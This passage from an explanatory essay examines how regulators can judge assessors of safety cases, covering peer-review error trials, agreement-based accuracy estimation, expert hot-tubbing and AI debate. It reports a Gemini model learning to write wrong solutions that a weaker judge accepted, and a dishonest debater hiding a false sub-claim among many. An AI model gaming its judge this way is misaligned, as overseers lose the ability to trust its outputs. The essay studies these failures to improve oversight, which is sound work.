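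Cooke also helped produce most of this favourable evidence. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. They add that some of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those from the standard software.

Another of Cooke's tests may matter more for disputes over competence because it doesn't involve weights. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each of the 49 panels 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert got a random mix of real experts' answers. If the experts differed only by luck, shuffling should make no difference to a panel's scores. In 20 panels, the real experts' average calibration was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled versions, and luck would produce only two or three such panels. So some experts are better than others at judging their own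 uncertainty, and a fairly short test can detect the difference.

However, this skill is different from telling sound safety cases from unsound ones. Cooke's reply to Clemen describes two imaginary forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second gives every dry day less than a 50 percent chance and every wet day more. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should listen to the second, who always separates wet days from dry ones, and so should a regulator who needs a yes or no on a safety case. Cooke thinks it's a mistake to score the second forecaster higher, since the percentages are badly wrong. He proposed a version of his scoring method for yes-or-no questions, but Hanea and Nane say that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more test questions. For verdicts on whole arguments, it is simpler to count correct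 flags and false alarms, as in the test of A and B.

### Journal referees and planted errors

Medical journals have run similar experiments. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers received three papers. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

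At the rate for the first paper, three reviewers working together would still miss more than a third of the major errors, even if each missed errors independently of the others. Real reviewers would probably miss more, because an error that is hard for one person to see tends to be hard for others too.

Training helped only a little. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that works on scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group at first, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. The trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection. Every test paper was flawed, so the trial couldn't show whether training would also make reviewers reject sound papers more often. A test of safety assessors should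 therefore include sound arguments.

Credentials did little to identify good reviewers. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers and compared their backgrounds with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics, among other things, failed to predict the ratings. In an experiment by Callaham, highly rated reviewers reported twice as many of the flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated ones, which suggests that the ratings measure something useful. How often reviewers recommended acceptance was a poor predictor of their ability to find flaws.

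### Fallacies in real safety arguments

Safety cases contain many errors that nobody planted. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers independently look for fallacies in three real safety cases. They found 29 in a case for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, two in a case for burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and 14 in a preliminary case for managing European airspace as a whole.

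In the aircraft case, for example, four premises supported the claim that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of them were only that someone had specified parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training was good. In the airspace case, the claim that the whole was safe rested on the safety of each region, and the argument left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

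In the aircraft case, one reviewer found 15 fallacies and the other found 18, but only four were on both lists. The disagreement was smaller than this suggests, because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring faulty inference after the first few times. But each reviewer also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, and the two reviewers chose different passages.

This study can't show how good either reviewer was, because nobody knew how many fallacies there were to find. The same is true of the people who reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, since the number of doubts they listed doesn't show how many problems they missed.

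To test how well assessors find flaws in safety arguments, an examiner needs to know in advance where the flaws are. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and professional engineers would mark which of a set of safety arguments were fallacious. Only some participants would have a list of 33 common fallacies to help them. Examiners could also draw on *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), which classifies real doubts about safety arguments.

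### Whether the test resembles the job

Someone who judges old arguments well may still judge a new one badly. Hanea and Nane say that test questions should have exactly the same format as the real ones, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. They cite studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. That is worrying for safety cases, because overall confidence in a case can depend heavily on whether the doubts about it are connected.

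The problem is greatest when the system is new. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite that had begun to infect a new species of oyster. There were no data on this combination, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same oyster species. An examiner could similarly test assessors on the safety case for an older AI model, whose behavior is now better known.

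An imperfect test can still be useful. Suppose A does much worse on the new kind of case than on the test, flagging 60 percent of flawed cases and 40 percent of sound ones. A's flag would then raise the probability of a flaw from 30 to 39 percent, which is still better than B's. But the regulator wouldn't know how much of A's skill had carried over, and might still take the flag to mean a 63 percent chance of a flaw.

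People may also try harder in an exam than at work. No exam would have shown that the Nimrod's independent adviser was going to sign off without reading the reports. A regulator could guard against this by occasionally mixing an unannounced test case in with the real ones.

### When one side rejects the test

A party that expects to lose may refuse to accept the test. Cooke wants everyone to commit to the method before they see any results. The method rests on principles such as openness to scrutiny and checking experts against real data, and Cooke argues that anyone who accepts these principles but rejects the method must say what further principle it violates. These demands make it harder to back out after a bad result, but they don't give anyone a reason to commit.

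Planted flaws make commitment easier because the two sides don't have to agree on whether the original argument was sound. The control engineer and the statistician may never agree on what the water company's 500 sensor trials prove. But if the examiner changes "500" to "50" without changing the claimed limit on the sensor's miss rate, both should accept that the new version contains an error that the old one didn't. The examiner then checks whether assessors find that error. If they object to something else, the examiner has to consider whether the objection is a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody planted.

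The choice of flaws can still decide who wins, since a statistician will probably spot a changed number and an engineer a badly placed valve. Each side could plant half the flaws, and the examiner could report the scores for each half separately. If each assessor does well only on the flaws their own side planted, the regulator has learned that it needs both assessors. Agreeing on the test material may take a while. Cooke and colleagues report that in a 2018 study of ice sheets, people spent more time agreeing on the best set of test questions than producing them.

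### Flaws that nobody knows how to find

An examiner can plant only the kinds of flaw that somebody has already recognised, and the worst flaw in an AI safety case may not be one of them. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a later trial in which researchers planted ten errors in each paper by breaking published reporting guidelines. A reviewer who knew the guidelines would already have a good idea of what to look for.

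Examiners can partly avoid this problem by using flaws that were discovered only after the argument was written. For example, they could give DeepMind's safety case to people who haven't read the published review and see whether any of them think of something like the CrowdStrike failure. Once a flaw becomes well known, though, finding it shows only that the assessor keeps up with the field.

Suppose half of all flawed safety cases have only flaws of an unknown kind, and that A is no more likely to flag those cases than to flag a sound one. A would then flag 50 percent of flawed cases, rather than the 80 percent estimated from the test. A flag would still raise the probability of a flaw from 30 to about 52 percent, but an approval would lower it only to about 21 percent, twice the figure based on the test. The regulator should therefore be more cautious about A's approvals than about A's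 objections.

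## Estimating competence when no answers are known

Sometimes nobody can write an answer key. The engineer and the statistician may disagree about every old safety case, and each may dismiss the other's planted flaws as trivial. The regulator can then use how often the assessors agree with one another to estimate their competence. This is better than treating the most eminent assessor's verdicts as the key, which would penalize everyone who was right where that assessor was wrong.

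Doctors have the same problem when they can't confirm a diagnosis. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patients' true condition. According to *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), Dawid and Skene studied five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The analyst starts by guessing each patient's true rating, for instance by taking the most common answer. The analyst then calculates how often each anaesthetist departs from those guesses, and revises the guesses by giving more weight to the anaesthetists who seem more accurate. These two steps are repeated until the estimates stop changing.

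### Working out accuracy from agreement

The simplest case has three assessors who give yes-or-no verdicts on the same safety cases. Suppose that each is equally accurate on sound and unsound cases, and that they make their mistakes independently. Two assessors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p1 and p2, they agree at the rate:

a12 = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

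The algebra is easier if accuracy and agreement are both measured from the level of guessing. Let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right, and let m = 2a − 1. The equation then becomes:

m12 = d1 × d2

The other two pairs give m13 = d1 × d3 and m23 = d2 × d3. Multiplying m12 by m13 and dividing by m23 removes d2 and d3:

d1² = m12 × m13 / m23

Suppose a regulator doesn't know whether any of the cases were sound, but knows that assessors 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of them, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The values of m are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so d1² is 0.64 and d1 is 0.8. The regulator can therefore estimate that assessor 1 is right 90 percent of the time. Dividing 0.48 by 0.8 gives a d2 of 0.6, or an estimated accuracy of 80 percent, and dividing 0.32 by 0.8 gives a d3 of 0.4, or 70 percent.

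Two assessors aren't enough, because one agreement rate can't determine two accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to just two AI classifiers, but it started the method off with 400 items that people had already labelled and built in an assumption that the classifiers were usually right.

Anthropologists use the same equation to study cultures whose beliefs they don't yet know. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, reasoned that tennis players would agree more about tennis than non-players would. They tested the method on 41 students who took a 40-question true-or-false quiz on general knowledge. Estimates of the students' knowledge based only on their agreement correlated at 0.93 with their real scores. The researchers then used the pattern of agreement among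 four of the students, two strong and two weak, to work out the answers, and got 37 of the 40 right.

With all 41 students, the method got one question wrong. Most of the students said that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, but it was Kirk Douglas. Romney and colleagues warn against relying too much on the inferred answer to any one question, which is a difficulty for a regulator who has only one safety case to decide.

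### Mirror images and shared mistakes

The three-assessor calculation has another solution. If d1, d2 and d3 are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, the product of each pair stays the same, so assessors who are right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time would agree as often as the ones in the example. The regulator therefore has to assume that most assessors do better than chance. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it could fail if developers with weak safety cases write the most polished documents and assessors trust polish. Most assessors could then be wrong more often than right.

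The assumption that assessors err independently is more doubtful. Suppose assessors 1 and 2 trained at the same school and always agree, though each is right only 70 percent of the time, while assessor 3 is right 90 percent of the time. Assessor 3 then agrees with each of them on 66 percent of cases. The formula gives d1² = 1 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1, so it puts the accuracy of assessors 1 and 2 at 100 percent and that of assessor 3 at 66 percent. A regulator who relied on these estimates would overrule the best assessor whenever the other two disagreed with that assessor.

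Assessors can make the same errors without copying each other. Walter and Irwig point out that clinicians with similar training are likely to misjudge the same patients in similar ways, and that a better observer outside the group may then look less skilful.

Two assessors who approve everything without reading it also agree perfectly. If 90 percent of safety cases are sound, the formula estimates that these two are right 100 percent of the time, and that a careful colleague who is actually right 90 percent of the time is right only 82 percent of the time. Romney and colleagues suggest measuring covariance instead of agreement when people may lean towards one answer. The regulator can catch the two assessors this way, because verdicts that never change have zero covariance with anyone else's.

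With three assessors, all three agreement rates are needed to estimate the three unknown accuracies, so none is left to test the assumptions. A fourth assessor makes a test possible. Suppose assessor 4 is right 80 percent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. If all four were independent, m12 × m34 would equal m13 × m24. But the first product is 0.48 and the second is about 0.08, so the regulator can tell that at least one assumption is false.

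The regulator still can't tell which assessors share their mistakes. In truth, assessors 1 and 2 do. But the agreement rates would be exactly the same if assessors 1 and 2 were never wrong, while assessors 3 and 4 were right only 66 and 62 percent of the time and shared their mistakes. In a real dispute, each side would presumably choose the explanation that favored it, and only outside evidence, such as where the assessors trained, could decide between the two explanations.

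A medical example shows how hard this is in practice. Three experienced readers each examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Walter and Irwig estimated that the readers missed 24, 36 and 25 percent of true cases, and that the second reader raised false alarms more than three times as often as either of the others. They concluded that this reader might be less accurate or using different criteria, but that the other two might also be sharing errors.

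The estimates were also very uncertain, despite the large number of men. The second reader's miss rate had a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been 20 or 50 percent. Only about 5 percent of the men, roughly 90, seem to have had the condition, and the others provide no information about how often a reader misses it. If unsound safety cases are rare, a regulator will have the same difficulty estimating how often an assessor approves one.

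Measuring agreement can also reveal that people don't share a standard. Romney and colleagues analysed how people in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases. When 24 townspeople said which diseases were contagious, a single pattern explained 69 percent of the variation in how much they agreed, and the next pattern explained only 8 percent. When 23 of them said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the first two patterns explained 23 and 20 percent. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no common set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines, so it made no sense to rate anyone's knowledge of the subject.

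A regulator could run the same check on assessors' verdicts. A result like the one for hot and cold medicines would suggest that the assessors disagree about standards and that it is premature to call some incompetent. A result like the one for contagion would suggest that they share a standard, but would not show that the standard is correct. The Guatemalan study measured how well people knew local beliefs about contagion, whether or not a doctor would accept them. If everyone who assesses AI safety cases had learned to trust the same misleading test, the highest-rated assessor would be the one whose verdicts followed that test most closely.

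### Letting assessors weight one another

Another approach is to ask assessors how much they respect each other's judgement. The statistician Morris DeGroot described a procedure for this in 1974, and Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later defended it as a rational way to reach consensus. Each person divides a total weight of 1 among the group's members, including themselves, and replaces their own estimate with the weighted average of the group's estimates. They repeat this until everyone has the same estimate.

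Suppose the engineer thinks the sensor misses 1 percent of overdoses, and the statistician thinks it misses 10 percent. In each round, both replace their estimate with a weighted average of the two. The engineer gives a weight of 0.9 to their own estimate and 0.1 to the statistician's, while the statistician gives 0.8 to their own and 0.2 to the engineer's. Their estimates are 1.9 and 8.2 percent after one round, and about 2.5 and 6.9 percent after two. The gap shrinks by 30 percent each round, and both estimates approach 4 percent.

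The engineer ends up with twice the statistician's influence because the statistician gave the engineer twice as much weight as the engineer gave in return. If the engineer had given the statistician only 0.01, they would have agreed on about 1.4 percent. The procedure therefore gives stubborn people more influence, whether or not they know more. The two also have no clear reason to keep averaging after the first round, since neither has learned anything new about the sensor.

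Lehrer argued that people who refuse to average in effect give everyone else a weight of zero, which he considered dogmatic. In a competence dispute, though, each side may think the other deserves zero. If a camp of engineers and a camp of statisticians give each other no weight, the engineers will stay at 1 percent and the statisticians at 10 percent, however many rounds of averaging they do.

A mediator whom both camps respect can change this. Suppose each camp gives a weight of 0.05 to a mediator who starts at 4 percent, keeps a weight of 0.1 on their own estimate, and divides the rest equally between the camps. Everyone eventually arrives at about 5.4 percent, though the gap between the camps takes 14 rounds to halve. This could be a good way to choose a number both camps can accept. But the weights are themselves opinions about who is competent, which is what the camps dispute, and averaging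 won't correct those opinions if they are wrong.

### Judging assessors by their consistency

David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that uses only an assessor's own ratings. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), they argue that experts must respond differently to different things and similarly to similar things. Their index divides how much an assessor's ratings vary between cases by how much they vary when the assessor rates the same case again.

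Suppose two assessors rate three safety cases from 0 to 100, and some weeks later rate them again with the names changed:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 85, then 75 | 55, then 45 | 25, then 15 | 36 |
| Assessor B | 70, then 50 | 60, then 40 | 50, then 30 | 1 |

The variance between A's ratings of different cases is 1,800 and the variance between A's repeated ratings of the same case is 50, which gives an index of 36. For B both variances are 200, so the index is 1. People who picked ratings at random would often get an index at least that high.

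The index did moderately well in an experiment where the right answer was known. Twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from several distances. The index ranked them using only how far each ball rolled, and its ranking correlated 0.68 with a ranking by how close their putts finished to the target. A measure of how close each golfer came to the group's average distances predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.89.

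Weiss and Shanteau present these qualities as necessary for expertise, but they aren't sufficient. An assessor who rated safety cases by page count would be perfectly consistent and would distinguish sharply between cases, and so would score higher than a thoughtful colleague who noticed something new on the second reading. A high score is therefore only a weak reason to trust an assessor, although a very low score is a good reason to doubt one.

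### Answers that are more popular than people expect

All methods based on agreement have trouble when most people are wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can sometimes choose a minority's answer. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

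One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. Since both groups predicted a lot of yes votes, "no" got a larger share of the votes than predicted, and "no" is the correct answer.

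Asking people how confident they were would not have been enough, because those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no rule using only votes and confidence can be right on every question. They construct two questions on which ideal reasoners would cast the same votes with the same confidence, although the right answer is yes to one and no to the other.

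Across 490 questions, the method made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48 percent fewer on state capitals but only 14 percent fewer on general knowledge. The questions also included skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose and artworks for professionals and laypeople to price.

The artwork judgments are probably the closest to judgments of safety cases. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised this only 10 percent of the time. Most art is cheap, and each professional reasonably took that into account, so a vote counted the same assumption once for every voter. Assessors who all know that most systems turn out to be safe could outvote a real warning in the same way. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive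 from 50 percent to about 25 percent.

In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explains that some evidence is widely known while other evidence is concentrated in small groups, and the method tries to give enough weight to the second kind. It can also give too much weight to a small group that is wrong. Suppose 10 percent of assessors believe that a model is scheming, and their colleagues expected only 3 percent to. The method would conclude that the model is scheming, even if the 10 percent all got the belief from the same mistaken blog post.

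The proof that the method works rules this out by assuming that everyone knows how people would vote if the model were scheming and how they would vote if it weren't. Two sides in a deep dispute probably don't share that knowledge. Prelec and colleagues say that the method is limited by people's evidence and competence, so if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

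Prelec and colleagues also warn about manipulation, which is much easier in a small group. Suppose three of five assessors approve a safety case, and all five predict 55 percent approval. Actual approval is 60 percent, which is higher than predicted, so approval wins. But if one of the assessors who voted against it dishonestly predicts 100 percent approval, the average prediction rises to 64 percent and rejection wins. Among 100 assessors, the same lie would move the average by less than half a percentage point. They suggest discouraging this by scoring people on the accuracy of their predictions and on whether their answers prove surprisingly popular.

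### Five assessors and one safety case

The engineer and the statistician can use any of these methods without agreeing on what makes an assessor competent, but each method requires them to agree on something else. Agreement rates require shared assumptions about chance and independence. Mutual weighting requires some mutual respect. The consistency index requires them to accept that an assessor's ratings vary for the right reasons, and Prelec's method requires them to accept a common view of how other people would vote.

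Whether assessors' errors are related may be easier to agree on than a definition of competence, especially before anyone knows the results. People can investigate whether two assessors had the same teachers or relied on the same tests. Recording verdicts before the assessors confer should also help keep their errors independent. Scientific American reports that some researchers found crowds did worse when their members could communicate, presumably because their errors became related.

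For a frontier AI model, lack of data may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose five people judge one safety case, and four approve it while one rejects it. Each pair of assessors then has an agreement rate of either 100 percent or zero. The verdicts fit perfectly whether the four are always right and the fifth is always wrong, or the reverse. If the regulator assumes that most assessors beat chance, the calculation favours the four, as a simple majority vote would.

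Walter and Irwig's way of counting gives 11 unknowns for five assessors: two error rates each, plus the share of cases that are unsound. One safety case provides only five verdicts. More assessors would help, but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that even estimating how often three people give each combination of answers normally takes many responses.

Precision depends mostly on the number of cases. In the example with accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent, verdicts on 100 cases would give the estimate for the best assessor a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 points if there were an answer key. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that, under suitable conditions, the error for a fixed group of at least three informative judges shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items. Matching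 the precision of an answer key would therefore take about seven times as many cases. The regulator would need roughly 950 cases to estimate the best assessor's accuracy to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence.

The regulator could get more data by asking for a separate verdict on every claim in a safety case. If the case had 40 claims, the standard error in the same example would be about 12 points, which might be enough to spot someone who was guessing. But the method assumes an assessor is equally skilled on every claim, which is unlikely when the claims come from several fields. An assessor who misunderstands the model could also make the same mistake on ten claims in a row, so 40 claims from one case provide less evidence than 40 separate cases would.

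## Making the argument checkable by more people

With only one safety case to judge, the regulator can't measure the competence of the engineer and the statistician precisely enough to choose between them. It can instead try to make the case easier to judge, so that the choice of judge matters less.

### Dividing the case

One way to let more people check a safety case is to send each claim in it to a different specialist. Far more people can check a claim about a valve than can check the whole case, and they are less likely to disagree about who is competent to do so.

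Even if each specialist's claim is correct, the claims together may not show that the plant is safe. Suppose an instrument technician confirms that the sensor reports an overdose within five minutes, and a mechanic confirms that the valve shuts within ten seconds of a signal. Both are right, but if water leaves the plant after three minutes, the overdose gets out. So somebody who knows the whole plant also has to check whether the plant would be safe if every specialist were right.

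Dividing an argument into pieces saves the most work when a checker can sample some of them and skip the rest. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible. Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of the published papers on it support it, and someone claims that two-thirds do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most half of the papers support it, so the person has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A checker who picks one paper at random from those said to support the assumption has at least a one in four chance of finding a false report, and ten picks would find one about 94 percent of the time. But if the person claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single false report could overturn the majority, so the checker has to read all 50.

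Most safety cases resemble the claim about 50 papers. Rushby wants the top claim to follow strictly from the sub-claims, which usually means they must all be true. If one of 40 sub-claims is false, a checker who samples one has a 1 in 40 chance of finding it. This strictness makes the logic easy to check, but it also makes sampling nearly useless.

Claims about overlapping safeguards are much easier to check by sampling. If either of two safeguards would be enough to prevent harm, an unsafe plant's safety case must contain two false claims, and checking either would reveal the problem. DeepMind's argument that Gemini lacked at least one of two necessary abilities has this form, but the reduction in checking depends on how the claims combine, which its reviewers disputed. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees at the start on how the sub-claims combine, but that may be what people disagree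 about in a dispute over a safety case.

### Counter-cases and recorded doubts

Critics can also make a case easier to judge by stating their doubts in a form that other people can follow. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), an early trial of an AI model as a critic, sorts such doubts, called defeaters, by what they attack. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think that a claim is false, an undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater shows that the conclusion could be false even if the premises are true. If critics have to say which kind they are raising, the water company can respond to the objection instead of the critic's qualifications.

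*Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and recommends writing a countercase, a complete argument that the top claim is false. People who build a case to support a system tend to interpret the evidence in its favour. To write a countercase, somebody has to interpret the evidence against it, as DeepMind's reviewers did.

If the developer keeps a list of defeaters and has to answer each one or record it as a residual doubt, a director who knows nothing about sensors can at least see which entries are still blank. A developer could cheat by filling the list with weak doubts and refuting them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and asks developers to record the severity of each doubt, the reason for dismissing it and the assumptions behind that reason. If the company dismisses a doubt about a dirty sensor because the sensor cleans itself every night, the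 card should say that. Anyone can then check the cleaning log, and if the nightly cleaning stops, reviewers know which doubt to reopen.

### Rival experts in the same witness box

Court judges regularly have to decide between experts whose work they couldn't do themselves. In the usual English procedure, each side's lawyer cross-examines the other side's expert, and the experts sometimes testify days apart. Jackson (2016), in *Concurrent Expert Evidence*, describes an Australian alternative that he brought to England, first in a Manchester pilot that began in 2010 and then in the court rules in 2013. The experts meet before the trial and write down where they agree and disagree. They then take the oath together, and the judge goes through the disagreements one by one, asking each expert for a view and letting them question each other. Lawyers may ask questions afterwards.

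This can work partly because experts' differences often come from what their clients told them. Oxera's *Using the ‘hot tub’* describes experts who had reached different conclusions from different assumptions, and nobody had asked them what they would conclude from the other side's assumptions. The regulator could ask the control engineer whether the safety case would still succeed if the model overdosed the water once a day, and ask the statistician whether it would succeed if that happened once a century. If each then reaches the other's conclusion, they disagree only about how often the model overdoses the water, and neither has any reason to call the other incompetent.

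People who have used the procedure mostly like it. In a survey for the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation Since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016), 83 percent of the judges thought it improved the quality of expert evidence, as did 84 percent of the lawyers and 60 percent of the experts. Every judge said it helped the court decide disputed points. But these are opinions, and nobody knows whether the judges decided more cases correctly. Almost 40 percent of the experts said they weren't asked the same questions as their opponent, and one called it "almost a case of 'who dominates wins'". The council also warned that experts' joint reports can list agreements that aren't real, so a regulator shouldn't assume the agreed points are safe to skip.

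The council's draft note for witnesses says that a court is very unlikely to use the procedure where there is a serious challenge to an expert's competence, independence or credibility, at least on those issues. Judge David Waksman, who oversaw the Manchester pilot, found that traditional cross-examination was still necessary in such cases. Hearing experts together may well stop a first-order dispute from turning into a competence dispute, but courts don't trust it to resolve a competence dispute that has already begun.

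### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave two opposed groups far more time than any court would. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and 11 who thought this very unlikely. Everyone in the worried group was a specialist in the subject, as were two of the sceptics. The other nine sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

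The participants read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions due to be resolved by about 2030 whose answers would change people's minds the most.

By the end, the median forecast of a catastrophe had fallen from 25 to 20 percent among the worried participants and risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the skeptics. Even this small change owed little to the discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

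One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair with one person from each side could expect the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Many of the other questions mattered to only one side. The worried group would learn most from progress in making AI systems do what people intend, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from seeing AI systems seek power harmfully. The near-term economic effects of AI weren't a strong crux for either group.

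The two groups disagreed mostly about the longer term. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. They differed over how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

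The results don't show that argument is useless. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a failure to listen probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Nor was the disagreement deep in the sense used earlier, because both sides named findings that would change their views, though no single finding before 2030 would change them much. The sceptics also doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are any use for predicting the future, whereas the worried group gave them more weight. That is a standards dispute, and explaining a particular argument more clearly won't settle it. To be consistent, someone who distrusts long arguments about AI risk should also be wary of a long argument that a model is safe.

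The Forecasting Research Institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so most assessors would probably change their views more. But the exercise didn't show which side was the better judge, and neither have short-term forecasting records so far. In a follow-up to an earlier tournament, the institute found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and that both had underestimated AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that the institute's 2030 questions should show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about long-term risks.

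### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two equally capable AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, who could be a person. Each debater tries to find the weakest point in the other's argument, then the weakest point in the defence of that point, until they reach something the judge can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another says that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code, and they end up disagreeing about which version of that library the live system runs. A person can look that up without understanding the program.

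Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with a million components could compute the answer, the judge of an ideal debate needs to inspect no more than about 23 bits of the debate. In practice, debaters miss things and judges have opinions of their own.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people and several AI models as judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Judges chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued sometimes for the true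 statement and sometimes for the false one.

| Judge and procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people, but only from worse than a coin toss to slightly better than one. The single adviser didn't help at all, which is a warning to any board that reads a developer's safety case without hearing from a critic. Most AI judges did not improve as much as people did. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance, but GPT-5.2's gain probably isn't.

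Earlier experiments also gave mixed results. As Carro and colleagues recount, short debates in 2022 didn't help judges answer questions about a text. Debates in 2023 and 2024 worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage they didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A developer also has information that a board can't see, but an outside critic often can't see it either, so a debate over a real safety case would be less equal than the debates in those experiments.

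Debate may be more useful for training AI systems than for helping a judge on a single occasion. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution. The Gemini model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers added a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The Gemini model's best accuracy was 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers based the reward on the correct answers instead.

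However, the judge in that experiment only had to decide whether the final answer was correct, while a regulator also has to decide whether the evidence supports the answer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can defeat this method by dividing a false claim into pieces so obscure that nobody can tell which is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose unplanned in experiments Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose a developer divides a safety claim into 100 sub-claims that must all be true, and exactly one is false. The critic knows that something is wrong but can't find it. If it has to attack a single sub-claim, it will pick a true one 99 times out of 100 and lose.

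In prover–estimator debate, the critic gives every sub-claim a probability, say 99 percent, instead of having to pick out the false one. The developer then has to choose one of these numbers and argue that it is too high or too low. If the developer can't locate the false sub-claim either, it can't show that any of the numbers is unreasonable, and the critic wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest critic can win this way on average without much more computing power than its opponent.

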